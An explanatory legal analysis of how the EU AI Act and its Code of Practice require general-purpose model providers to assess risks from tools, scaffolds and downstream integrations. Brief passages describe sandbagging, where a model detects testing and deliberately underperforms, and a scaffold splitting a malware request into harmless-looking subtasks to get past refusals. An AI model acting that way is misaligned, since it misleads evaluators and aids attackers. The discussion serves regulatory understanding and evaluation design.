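# How far providers of general-purpose AI models must assess the systems others build with them

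## Models, the systems built on them, and who answers for what

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Most people use these models through a product such as a chatbot, coding tool, search page or customer-service agent, often one that a different company made. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), whose rules for these models have applied since August 2025, distinguishes the model from the product and attaches separate duties to each. It also requires the makers of the most capable models to assess the large-scale risks that may come from the models' use. A company that has just trained such a model therefore has to work out how far its assessment should cover products that other companies have yet to build.

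### One model, four parties

In one example, a company (the model provider) trains a large language model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. A software firm pays for access and builds a customer-service agent. An online shop buys the agent, and a shopper asks it for a refund.

The model provider decides what the model learns and which requests it should refuse. It holds the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and it writes the terms of use. It can also read the text that passes through its interface, as far as its contracts and privacy promises allow, but that text gives a limited view of what the system does. When the agent settles on a refund, the model only produces a line of text with a request to refund €80 to a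 certain customer. The software firm's code reads the line and moves the money. The provider may be unable to tell whether the payment was real or a rehearsal in a test account.

Everything between the model and the shop's own systems belongs to the software firm, the downstream provider. It writes the agent's standing instructions, picks its tools (functions the model can call, such as a search of past orders or a payment), sets the permissions on each tool and decides how many steps the agent may take before stopping. A scaffold is software that lets a model plan, act in steps, call tools and keep notes. An integration is the combination of scaffold, tools, permissions, instructions and computing budget. The firm can log everything its agent does, but it cannot inspect the model's training data and knows only what the model's provider discloses about its dangerous abilities.

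The shop connects its customer database and payment account, and decides whether an employee must approve large refunds. It notices when refunds go wrong but may never learn why. The shopper sees a chat window and controls only what goes into it, but could use that input to try to trick the agent.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list an agent much like this one among common types, alongside agents that rank job applicants, commit code and pay invoices. They note that the great majority are built the same way internally, with a language model that calls tools. Their legal treatment differs according to the field they work in, the external actions they take and whose rights those actions affect, none of which the model provider decides.

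The provider has even less control when other companies can change or copy the model. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples. It alters the weights, so a company that fine-tunes a model (a downstream modifier) ends up with a version the provider never tested. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights on their own servers. With these closed weights, a provider can monitor traffic, cut off a customer or update the model. Other providers publish the weights for anyone to download. The software firm can then run a copy on its own machines, where the provider cannot see how it is used or recall it.

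### Model and system in the AI Act

The Act's definitions follow roughly the same lines. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The legal definition therefore includes the model's suitability for use in other people's products. The software firm in the example is a downstream provider because it provides an AI system that integrates a model. A model provider that builds a product on its own model is also a downstream provider. The shop is a deployer because it is a business that uses the system under its own authority.

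The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent is a system and never a model, so when an agent is built on somebody else's model, regulators have both the system and the model to supervise, each with its own responsible company. They also point out that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026.

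Who counts as a model provider depends partly on training compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is presumptively general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, images or video. A company that fine-tunes such a model becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then its documentation duties cover only the modification. Few customers use anywhere near that much. The Commission says it set the threshold high to spare the vast majority of companies that build on existing models. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them. In practice, they leave the original provider as the only company with duties for the model in most supply chains.

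### Two layers of duty for model providers

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, that the AI Office and national authorities can request. It must also give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. This information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, and the infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

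All of this information passes down the supply chain. Article 53 does not require the software firm to tell the model provider what it has built.

A second layer applies to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the supply chain. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. In July 2025, the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025)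 counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class. Models released under open-source licences can be exempt from the documentation duties of Article 53, but not if they carry systemic risk.

For these models, *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to assess matters most here, because it covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The definition of systemic risk also covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety,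 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The word "use" makes it hard to justify testing a model in isolation and ignoring every product around it. But the Article doesn't specify how much use, or whose, the provider has to consider.

The duties on providers of high-risk systems start from the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the Act, so its provider must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 17, which include risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A model provider has no single purpose to start from. The harms also differ in scale. A biased ranking at one employer is a matter for the provider and the user of the recruitment agent, whereas Article 55 concerns dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of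 human control over AI.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Other EU laws, including data protection law, already apply to a recruitment agent. Within the AI Act, though, the main risk-assessment duty now in force falls on the model provider and covers only systemic risks.

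### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify a method of assessment, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all model providers, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting through three rounds of consultation, which drew over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions.

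A provider that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (a "signatory") commits, under its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to writing a Framework that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Before it places a model on the market, it must identify the model's systemic risks (Commitment 2), analyse them (Commitment 3), decide by criteria fixed beforehand whether they are acceptable (Measure 4.1) and add safeguards if they are not. It then explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report.

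In recital (b) of the chapter, signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models "and not AI systems", but also that assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software that may surround the model and the computing resources available when it runs. More specific provisions put the second point into practice. Appendix 1.3 lists affordances (what a model's setting makes possible, such as access to tools) among the sources of risk, and the rules on evaluation require tests to match the conditions in which the provider expects people to use the model.

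Signing the Code is voluntary, and its statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, only European harmonised standards, the technical norms that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request, bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider complies. CSET wrote that signing the Code brings this presumption too, but the Act says only that providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard appears. Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Providers that don't sign must show that other measures achieve compliance, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, which makes the Code something of a yardstick for them too. They can also expect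 more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can still be fined, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Office will take their commitments into account when it sets the amount.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. A European Commission list from April 2026 had 28 names, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Between the two lists, eight names were removed and one was added, and none of the eight was among the largest developers. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the Code restricts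 innovation, and is still not on the list. Neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Article 55 binds any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it has signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish breaches of the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, acting through the AI Office, to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters and that it can be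 fined for refusing a request for information. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office plans to begin with technical talks with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers, such as fines, only if talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has already used the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the Office's staff at 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and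 34 on regulation and compliance. With so few staff, the Office will probably have to rely heavily on what providers tell it about their own testing.

The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, days before these powers did. It delayed the high-risk rules and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. It left the 10^25 presumption and the duties in Article 53 unchanged. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out that the proposed delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over model providers.

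Who supervises a product depends on who made it. For the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also provides the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An independent firm sells the refund agent, so different regulators supervise the agent and the model. If the model provider sold the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both. The AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to report suspected breaches by the companies whose models they use, so it may learn some of what happens in products that way.

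Before release, though, that knowledge is divided between the model provider and the firms that will build on the model. The provider can test its model for months and still be unable to list the products that will contain it. The software firm knows its tools, its permissions and its customers, but it did not train the model and is unlikely to have the means to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Recital (e) of the Safety and Security chapter encourages the two to cooperate, if necessary under agreements to share information, but many of the firms that will build on a model are not yet customers on the day of its release. Article 55 puts the duty to assess systemic risk on the provider, so the question is how many of those unknown uses the provider must foresee, and how many it must build and test.

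## How the Code counts tools, access and reach as sources of risk

A model provider's duty to consider other companies' products starts with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text, defines it as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that can spread at scale along the supply chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

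In this definition, "reasonably foreseeable" describes effects, so on its plain wording a provider does not have to foresee the particular product that causes the harm. If a provider can foresee that its model will help people carry out large cyberattacks, it hardly matters whether it knew about the agent one of them used. Reach also counts, since it can make the market impact significant by itself. Because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a new tool or a million new users can raise the risk even if the model's weights don't change.

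Recital (b) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies the same phrase to the architecture, software and computing resources of the products behind those effects. Samwald and colleagues explain that these things matter to a model's effects, for example because they can change how well its safeguards work. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse to write malware. In a chat window, the refusal may be enough to stop a user. But a scaffold could split the same job into twenty small programming tasks, none of which looks like malware, and the model might complete them all. With more computing resources, the scaffold could keep trying other ways to split the job.

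A recital guides how to read the provisions that commit signatories to particular steps, but it does not itself commit them to any. Under recital (i), signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under recital (g), they should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, so a provider cannot simply assume that its next model will have as many users as its last.

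### Abilities, tendencies and circumstances

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter sorts possible sources of systemic risk into three lists. Appendix 1.3.1 lists fourteen capabilities, or things a model can do, such as attacking computer systems, planning far ahead or operating autonomously. Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as making up facts, discriminating or disregarding the law. Appendix 1.3.3, headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", lists thirteen items. The glossary does not define "affordance", and the heading does not show which of the thirteen are affordances, but most of the items concern the circumstances in which a model works.

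The Code lists tool use as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. Item 13 of Appendix 1.3.1 is the capability to use tools, including "computer use", in which a model operates software through the same screens and buttons as a person. A model acquires this ability in training and has it in every product built on it. Item 1 of Appendix 1.3.3 is access to tools, which depends on whoever builds the system. The model behind the refund agent may be able to write and run code, but it cannot use that ability if the software firm connects it only to an order search and a payment function. Likewise, access to a command line is of little use to a model that cannot write a working command. The provider can test the ability before release but may have to guess what access the model will have.

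The thirteen items fall into five rough groups, and the model provider controls only some of them.

| Group | Items in Appendix 1.3.3 | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and freedom to act | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems (1); scalability (2); level of human oversight (4) | Downstream provider and deployer |
| Release and protection | Release and distribution strategy (3); vulnerability to removal of guardrails (5); vulnerability to theft or leaks (6); weak infrastructure security (7); lack of explainability or transparency (11) | Model provider |
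| Reach | Number of business users and end-users (8) | Customers, within limits the model provider sets |
| Misuse and surroundings | Balance between attackers and defenders (9); vulnerability of the environment affected (10); inappropriate use (13) | Users, attackers and society at large |
| Other AI systems | Interactions with other models and systems (12) | Several downstream providers at once |

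The items on connections describe much of what turns a model into an agent. Item 1 includes other AI models among the tools and treats extra computing power as a form of access, since it may let a model work faster. Scalability includes running many copies in parallel. For the refund agent, the level of human oversight depends on whether the shop requires an employee to approve large payments, a setting the model provider never sees.

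Providers decide how to release their models, but they do not always examine that decision closely. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment. Trusted access programmes, which open a model to selected users on special terms, get less consistent attention, even though they may materially change the model's risks. Publishing a model's weights is a more familiar example of a release decision that affects risk. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away, so a decision about distribution (item 3) also affects how easily attackers can remove the guardrails (item 5).

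Reach includes people who are not the provider's customers. Item 8 covers the end-users of any AI system that contains the model, so the shoppers who talk to the refund agent count, although they have no contract with the model provider and may not know which model they are talking to. The provider can count its business customers but has to estimate how many end-users they serve.

A system's surroundings can affect how it performs even when everyone involved means well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt failed. A second, with improved models and better oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses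 were trivial and far from systemic risk, but a company that had tested the system only in its own offices would have badly misjudged how it would perform in someone else's.

Interactions between AI systems overlap with two of the propensities in Appendix 1.3.2, collusion and conflict with other systems. A provider can test whether its model tends to collude by having copies of it interact. Reproducing the model's interactions with another company's agent is harder, especially if that agent does not exist yet.

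It is unclear how thoroughly a provider must examine these sources of risk. CSET reads the chapter as requiring providers to examine sources beyond capabilities, but the wording is a little looser. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to analyse "relevant characteristics" of possible risks, "such as" their sources, and Appendix 1.3 calls its entries "potential" sources. A signatory probably does not need a separate finding on each of the thirteen items, but it would struggle to reconcile leaving out tools altogether with recital (b). The list is also non-exhaustive, so a source can matter without being on it.

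The European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions indicate which entries it considers relevant to agents. These are the capabilities for autonomy and long-horizon planning and, from Appendix 1.3.3, access to tools, human oversight and interactions with other AI. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", so the list suggests its priorities but is not a settled interpretation.

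### Tools and reach as grounds for designation

Some of the same features can determine whether a provider has these duties. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex. Criterion (e) concerns benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Criterion (f) concerns whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Commission presumes once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users. The other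 four concern the model's size, training data, training compute, and types of input and output.

No single criterion determines the outcome, since *Recital 111* (European Commission) calls for an overall assessment. But the European Commission says in its answer on agents that factors such as autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". In its separate questions and answers on general-purpose models, it also says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Under Article 52(4), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, without a new law.

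Annex XIII puts tools under the evaluation of capabilities, whereas the Code lists access to tools as an affordance. The annex also refers to the tools a model "has access to" as if they were fixed, but they vary with each integration. A company with a mid-sized model might therefore come under Article 55 partly because of the tools its customers had connected to the model. Recital 111 seems to allow for something like this, since it states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release or when deployers interact with it.

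The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter emphasize the model's own abilities. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They regard the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the legal definition, and they urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to that frontier. This view is compatible with the Code's treatment of tools as a source of risk if tools count as evidence of what a model can do once equipped. A modest model would then qualify if a good scaffold made it perform like a leading one, but not merely because it had many tools. But Article 51 also allows designation for equivalent "impact", so one could argue for designating a model mainly because of its reach.

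This hardly matters for the largest developers, because their leading models exceed the compute threshold anyway. These developers have to decide which forms of a model to assess.

### Versions with different tools

Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including those fine-tuned for different purposes, with access to different tools or with different safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards and those that many people use. A provider that sells a plain chat version and another with a built-in tool for running code therefore has one model to assess, and it cannot base the assessment on the chat version alone.

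The glossary does not say whose tools create a new version. When the software firm connects its payment function to the model, it might be making a new version (the broader reading) or just a product that contains an existing version (the narrower reading). The glossary's definition of "use" of a model supports the broader reading, because it includes use by the signatory "or other actors". The narrower reading fits the rest of the text better. Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools and changes in integrations as separate grounds for updating the Model Report, and recital (b) says the chapter is not relevant for providers of AI systems as such. Under the narrower reading, the assessment still includes the refund agent as a circumstance that affects the risk, but the provider does not have to put the agent through the whole process as a version of its model.

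### One model in two settings

An affordance can change what a model can do without changing its weights. For example, a hypothetical model that writes competent code can only produce text when people use it in a chat window, but a scaffold can let it run code and open network connections.

Under Measure 2.1, the provider first identifies the systemic risks. These include cyber offence in both settings, because signatories must always include the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At this step, the analysis of sources matters for other risks, such as an accidental failure of critical infrastructure. In the chat setting, an engineer would read the model's advice before acting on it, but with network access the model might send a faulty command itself. That difference could turn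 a remote possibility into an identified systemic risk, provided it also meets the three parts of the legal definition.

Measure 2.2 requires an appropriate number of scenarios for each identified risk, in appropriate detail. For cyber offence in the chat setting, an inexperienced attacker might ask for a program, run it on their own computer, paste the error message back and ask for a correction. In the tool setting, the attacker might only name a target, and the model then scans it, tries an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), reads the result and tries again. In a third scenario, with no attacker, a model doing routine work reaches a computer that nobody meant it to access.

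These scenarios call for different evaluations under Measure 3.2. For the chat setting, the provider could use sets of questions and answers, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do with and without the model's help. For the tool setting, it could give the model a practice network and see how far it gets. Results on the questions would not show whether the model can attack a network. Even a model that does poorly on them might correct some of its mistakes once it can run its code and see what fails. Appendix 3.2 governs how closely the test setup must match the conditions of use.

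Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 traces how a model could lead to harm. In a chat setting, the harm depends on a person acting on the model's output, and that person's skill and patience limit what happens. Much of that limit disappears once the model has tools, and the obstacles are then permissions, network filters, spending caps and whoever monitors the logs. The downstream provider controls most of these. To model the risk, the model provider therefore has to make assumptions about safeguards it did not build, and Measure 7.3 requires it to explain in the Model Report its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model.

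Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity. Suppose that one break-in attempt in a hundred succeeds, whether a person makes it through the chat window or the scaffold makes it. The person manages ten attempts in a month, and the scaffold makes 10,000. The expected number of successful break-ins rises from 0.1 to 100, so the risk grows a thousandfold even though the model is no better at any single attempt. These figures are invented, and tools would probably raise the success rate, but holding it equal isolates the effect of access and scale.

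### Capability tiers and the risks they miss

Measure 4.1 fits awkwardly with this because it requires a signatory to decide whether a risk is acceptable by dividing it into tiers defined in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics, but need not. For the four specified risks, it can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion.

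If the provider in the example bases its cyber tiers on the success rate per attempt, the model is in the same tier with and without tools. Under Measure 1.1, the provider's Framework links each tier to the safeguards it will need, so an affordance that leaves the tier unchanged does not trigger the safeguards of a higher tier, even if it multiplies the expected harm.

Basing tiers on capabilities makes sense because a provider can measure them before release, when it doesn't yet know how many customers it will have or what tools and permissions they will use. A limit based on the number of agents with network access would be hard to check at that point and soon out of date. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that a model has clear boundaries at deployment and its risks then stay fairly stable. They say this assumption can easily fail for agents.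 A tier based on capabilities alone has the same weakness, because customers can keep adding connections after the score is final.

The Code compensates for this in several places. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the provider must take into account everything it learned in identifying and analysing that risk, including about affordances. It must also include a safety margin for limits, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold, and "customers connect the model to the open internet" could be one of them. Affordances can also serve as trigger points for lighter tests under Measure 1.2. A signatory that found a thousandfold increase in expected harm and ignored it because the tier had not changed would therefore breach the Code. The Code does not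 specify how much weight an affordance should have or how wide the margin should be, so two careful providers could reach different decisions about the same model.

Under Appendix 2.2, a difference in affordances can matter even when capabilities are the same. The appendix lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already found acceptable, which removes some duties, such as evaluation by outside experts. To qualify, the model must have equal or lower benchmark scores and no known difference in affordances that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in systemic risk. If the provider had assessed only the chat version, the version with code execution and network access would probably fail this test even with identical scores.

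A provider can also account for some affordances in the tier itself by testing the model with tools attached. The glossary defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of what a model can likely attain, and a model that runs and corrects its own code during a test may earn a higher capability score and reach a higher tier. Testing can capture the effect of tools and computing power in this way, but not the number of users, the strength of human oversight or the security of the weights, because these do not change the test score. The score also reflects only the tools the provider chose to connect.

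## Which integrations the Code requires tests to match

Appendix 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter limits that choice. It governs how evaluators must elicit a model's capabilities, and its second paragraph comes closest to specifying which integrations they must take into account. The European Commission cites that paragraph as one of the provisions that implement the duty to consider a model's "agentic use".

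### The wording of Appendix 3.2

The first paragraph sets a general standard that elicitation must be at least state of the art and must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and deception. Under-elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is because evaluators gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Deception includes sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Samwald and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the computing budget, scaffolding and tools. Their glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice, so a provider can't just copy what other companies usually do.

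The second paragraph requires tests to match, at a minimum, the model's "expected use context" and the skill of the people who might misuse the model.

To apply the rule on misuse, the provider uses the risk scenarios it wrote under Measure 2.2. If one of them involves a ransomware gang, the evaluators must be able to get as much out of the model as such a gang could. To do this, they might split an attack into harmless-looking tasks or write a scaffold. The rule concerns the gang's ability, not its actual tools, so it applies even when the provider doesn't know what real gangs have built.

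The Code doesn't specify how skilled these people are. Its security rules describe the outside attackers a provider should secure its model against (roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million). For misuse, however, the provider writes the scenarios, so it largely decides how capable an attacker its tests must imitate.

The expected use context includes ordinary, well-meaning use. It matters most for loss of control, since a model can escape its operators' control without anybody intending harm. The Code doesn't define the expected use context, but it gives "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" as an example of what to match. "Equivalent" suggests that a provider may build a stand-in with the same kinds of tools instead of obtaining the real product. To determine the context, the provider must take account of integrations "planned or considered for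 the model" under point (2)(a) and some that people already use with similar models under point (2)(b). The words "as informed by" make these integrations evidence of the context, so the provider probably doesn't have to test each one separately.

Point (2)(a) does not specify whose plans count. The provider's own product plans clearly do, and on the plain wording a partner's or customer's plans do too. "Considered" is broad enough to include an idea that a product team is still discussing, but probably not one it has dropped, because a dropped idea is poor evidence of expected use. The point does not expressly require the provider to know about the plan, but a provider cannot base its tests on a plan it has never heard of.

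Point (2)(b) has more conditions. Someone must currently be using the integration with a similar model, the provider must know about it, and the provider must be unable to exclude a similar use of its own model. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the provider assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Rivals' models and the provider's own previous model can qualify. Taken literally, though, the definition means that a model far ahead of everything on the market has no similar model, so point (2)(b) would add nothing to its testing, even though such a model needs testing most. A purposive reading avoids this, since developers will probably connect the new model to the same agents they used with last year's best one.

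Under the condition about excluding similar use, a provider must match an integration unless it can rule out such use, even if it thinks the use unlikely. A technical obstacle might be enough to rule it out, for example if an agent works from pictures of a screen and the model can't process images. A ban in the terms of use is a much weaker reason, because customers may ignore it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission takes a similar line on high-risk systems in its draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a disclaimer in the terms of service won't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that publishes its model's weights can rule out almost no uses of it.

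The "and/or" between the two points probably allows for models that have only one of the two kinds of integration. It could also be read as letting a provider work from its own plans and ignore what people do with rival models, but that reading fits badly with a paragraph that sets a minimum.

### Actual knowledge and reasonable foresight

Recital (b)'s phrase "as reasonably foreseeable" sets an objective test of what a careful provider could have foreseen, whereas point (2)(b) depends on what the provider actually knows. The chapter uses the language of reasonable foresight in Measures 4.2 and 7.2 and in Appendix 2.2, so the drafters evidently could have used it in point (2)(b) but chose "known" instead. This weighs against reading "known" as "ought to have known".

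The Code also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the provider's. If a sales engineer has helped a customer connect the provider's previous model to laboratory robots, the provider presumably knows about it, even if nobody told the evaluators.

Read alone, point (2)(b) could reward a provider for not looking for integrations. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One has a team that tracks the agents developers use with rival models, and it has found forty. The other has no such team and has heard of only three, so it has thirty-seven fewer integrations to consider.

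Other parts of the chapter narrow the gap. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that is not tied to their own model, in a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use it when they design their evaluations. A provider that did no research would therefore breach Measure 3.1, regardless of Appendix 3.2. The suggested methods include web searches, market analyses and reviews of incident databases. But these are only examples, and the Code illustrates market analysis with the capabilities of other models, without mentioning products built on them. A provider could thoroughly survey its rivals' benchmark scores without learning anything about agents.

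When a company tests a new model, its knowledge includes what it learned from the customers of earlier models through monitoring after release under Measure 3.5. A company releasing its first model has no such history.

The best protection is probably the first paragraph of Appendix 3.2, which has no knowledge condition. If evaluators test a model with a weak scaffold while much better ones are freely available, they have under-elicited it, even if they had not heard of the better ones. A provider can hardly stay at the forefront of the field without following its developments. This argument works for integrations that make a model more capable, but less clearly for technically ordinary ones with unusual access, such as a simple agent connected to a hospital's drug-ordering system.

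Recital (i), the rule of purposive interpretation, supports reading these provisions together as a duty to look for integrations. It doesn't allow "known" to be read as "foreseeable", but it makes deliberate ignorance very hard to defend. A company that told its evaluators not to read about agents would be avoiding the assessment the chapter is meant to ensure.

Article 55 of the Act is stricter than point (2)(b), because it has no exception for uses the provider hadn't noticed. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could satisfy the wording of Appendix 3.2 and still breach the Act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an academic article on how the Act allocates obligations along the supply chain, also points towards an objective standard, because it builds on principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability rather than actual knowledge.

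There is still a reasonable case for the knowledge test. Evaluators can only reproduce integrations they know about, and arguments over what a provider should have foreseen tend to happen after something has gone wrong, when almost anything looks foreseeable. A test of actual knowledge avoids those arguments, provided that providers have a real duty to search for integrations. As written, that duty probably covers agents popular enough for basic market research to find. It is much weaker for companies' internal tools and for products in specialist markets, where the AI Office would have to show what the provider knew.

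### One model and five integrations

Suppose a provider is about to release a model through its API and keep the weights closed. The model is slightly more capable than rival providers' best models, and the provider has written risk scenarios for cyber offence and loss of control.

The provider's own coding agent goes on sale the same day. The agent is clearly a planned integration under point (2)(a), and the provider knows every detail of it, so the provider's tests must match the agent's scaffold and tools. If engineers are still changing the agent in the final week, evaluators can use an equivalent version.

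Suppose a partner has announced an assistant, built on the model, that will manage office computers. The provider's tests should match this integration, because it is planned and the appendix does not limit point (2)(a) to the provider's own plans. How closely they should match it is arguable, because the partner may keep its scaffold secret. The provider could ask for details under an information-sharing agreement of the kind recital (e) mentions, or build a stand-in with the announced tools. The provider could not match an integration that the partner had told nobody about.

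The third integration is a popular open-source agent that browses the web and runs programs. People use it with rival models and can switch models by pasting in a different API key. Point (2)(b) fits this case almost exactly. The provider could hardly claim not to have heard of the agent, and it can't exclude a similar use unless it can block the agent's traffic in practice. Its tests must therefore match the agent. The provider's best counterargument concerns similarity, which is a weak argument if the new model is only slightly ahead of its rivals and a stronger one if the lead is larger.

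A criminal group has written private software that supplies the model with stolen passwords and hacking tools. Point (2)(b) doesn't apply because the provider doesn't know about this software, but the rule on misuse applies if the group resembles an attacker in one of the provider's scenarios. The evaluators must be as good as the group at getting results from the model, though they don't have to recreate the group's software.

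It is arguable whether the scenarios include attackers this skilled, but a provider would struggle to justify leaving them out. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group most likely sponsored by the Chinese state used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude for cyber-espionage.

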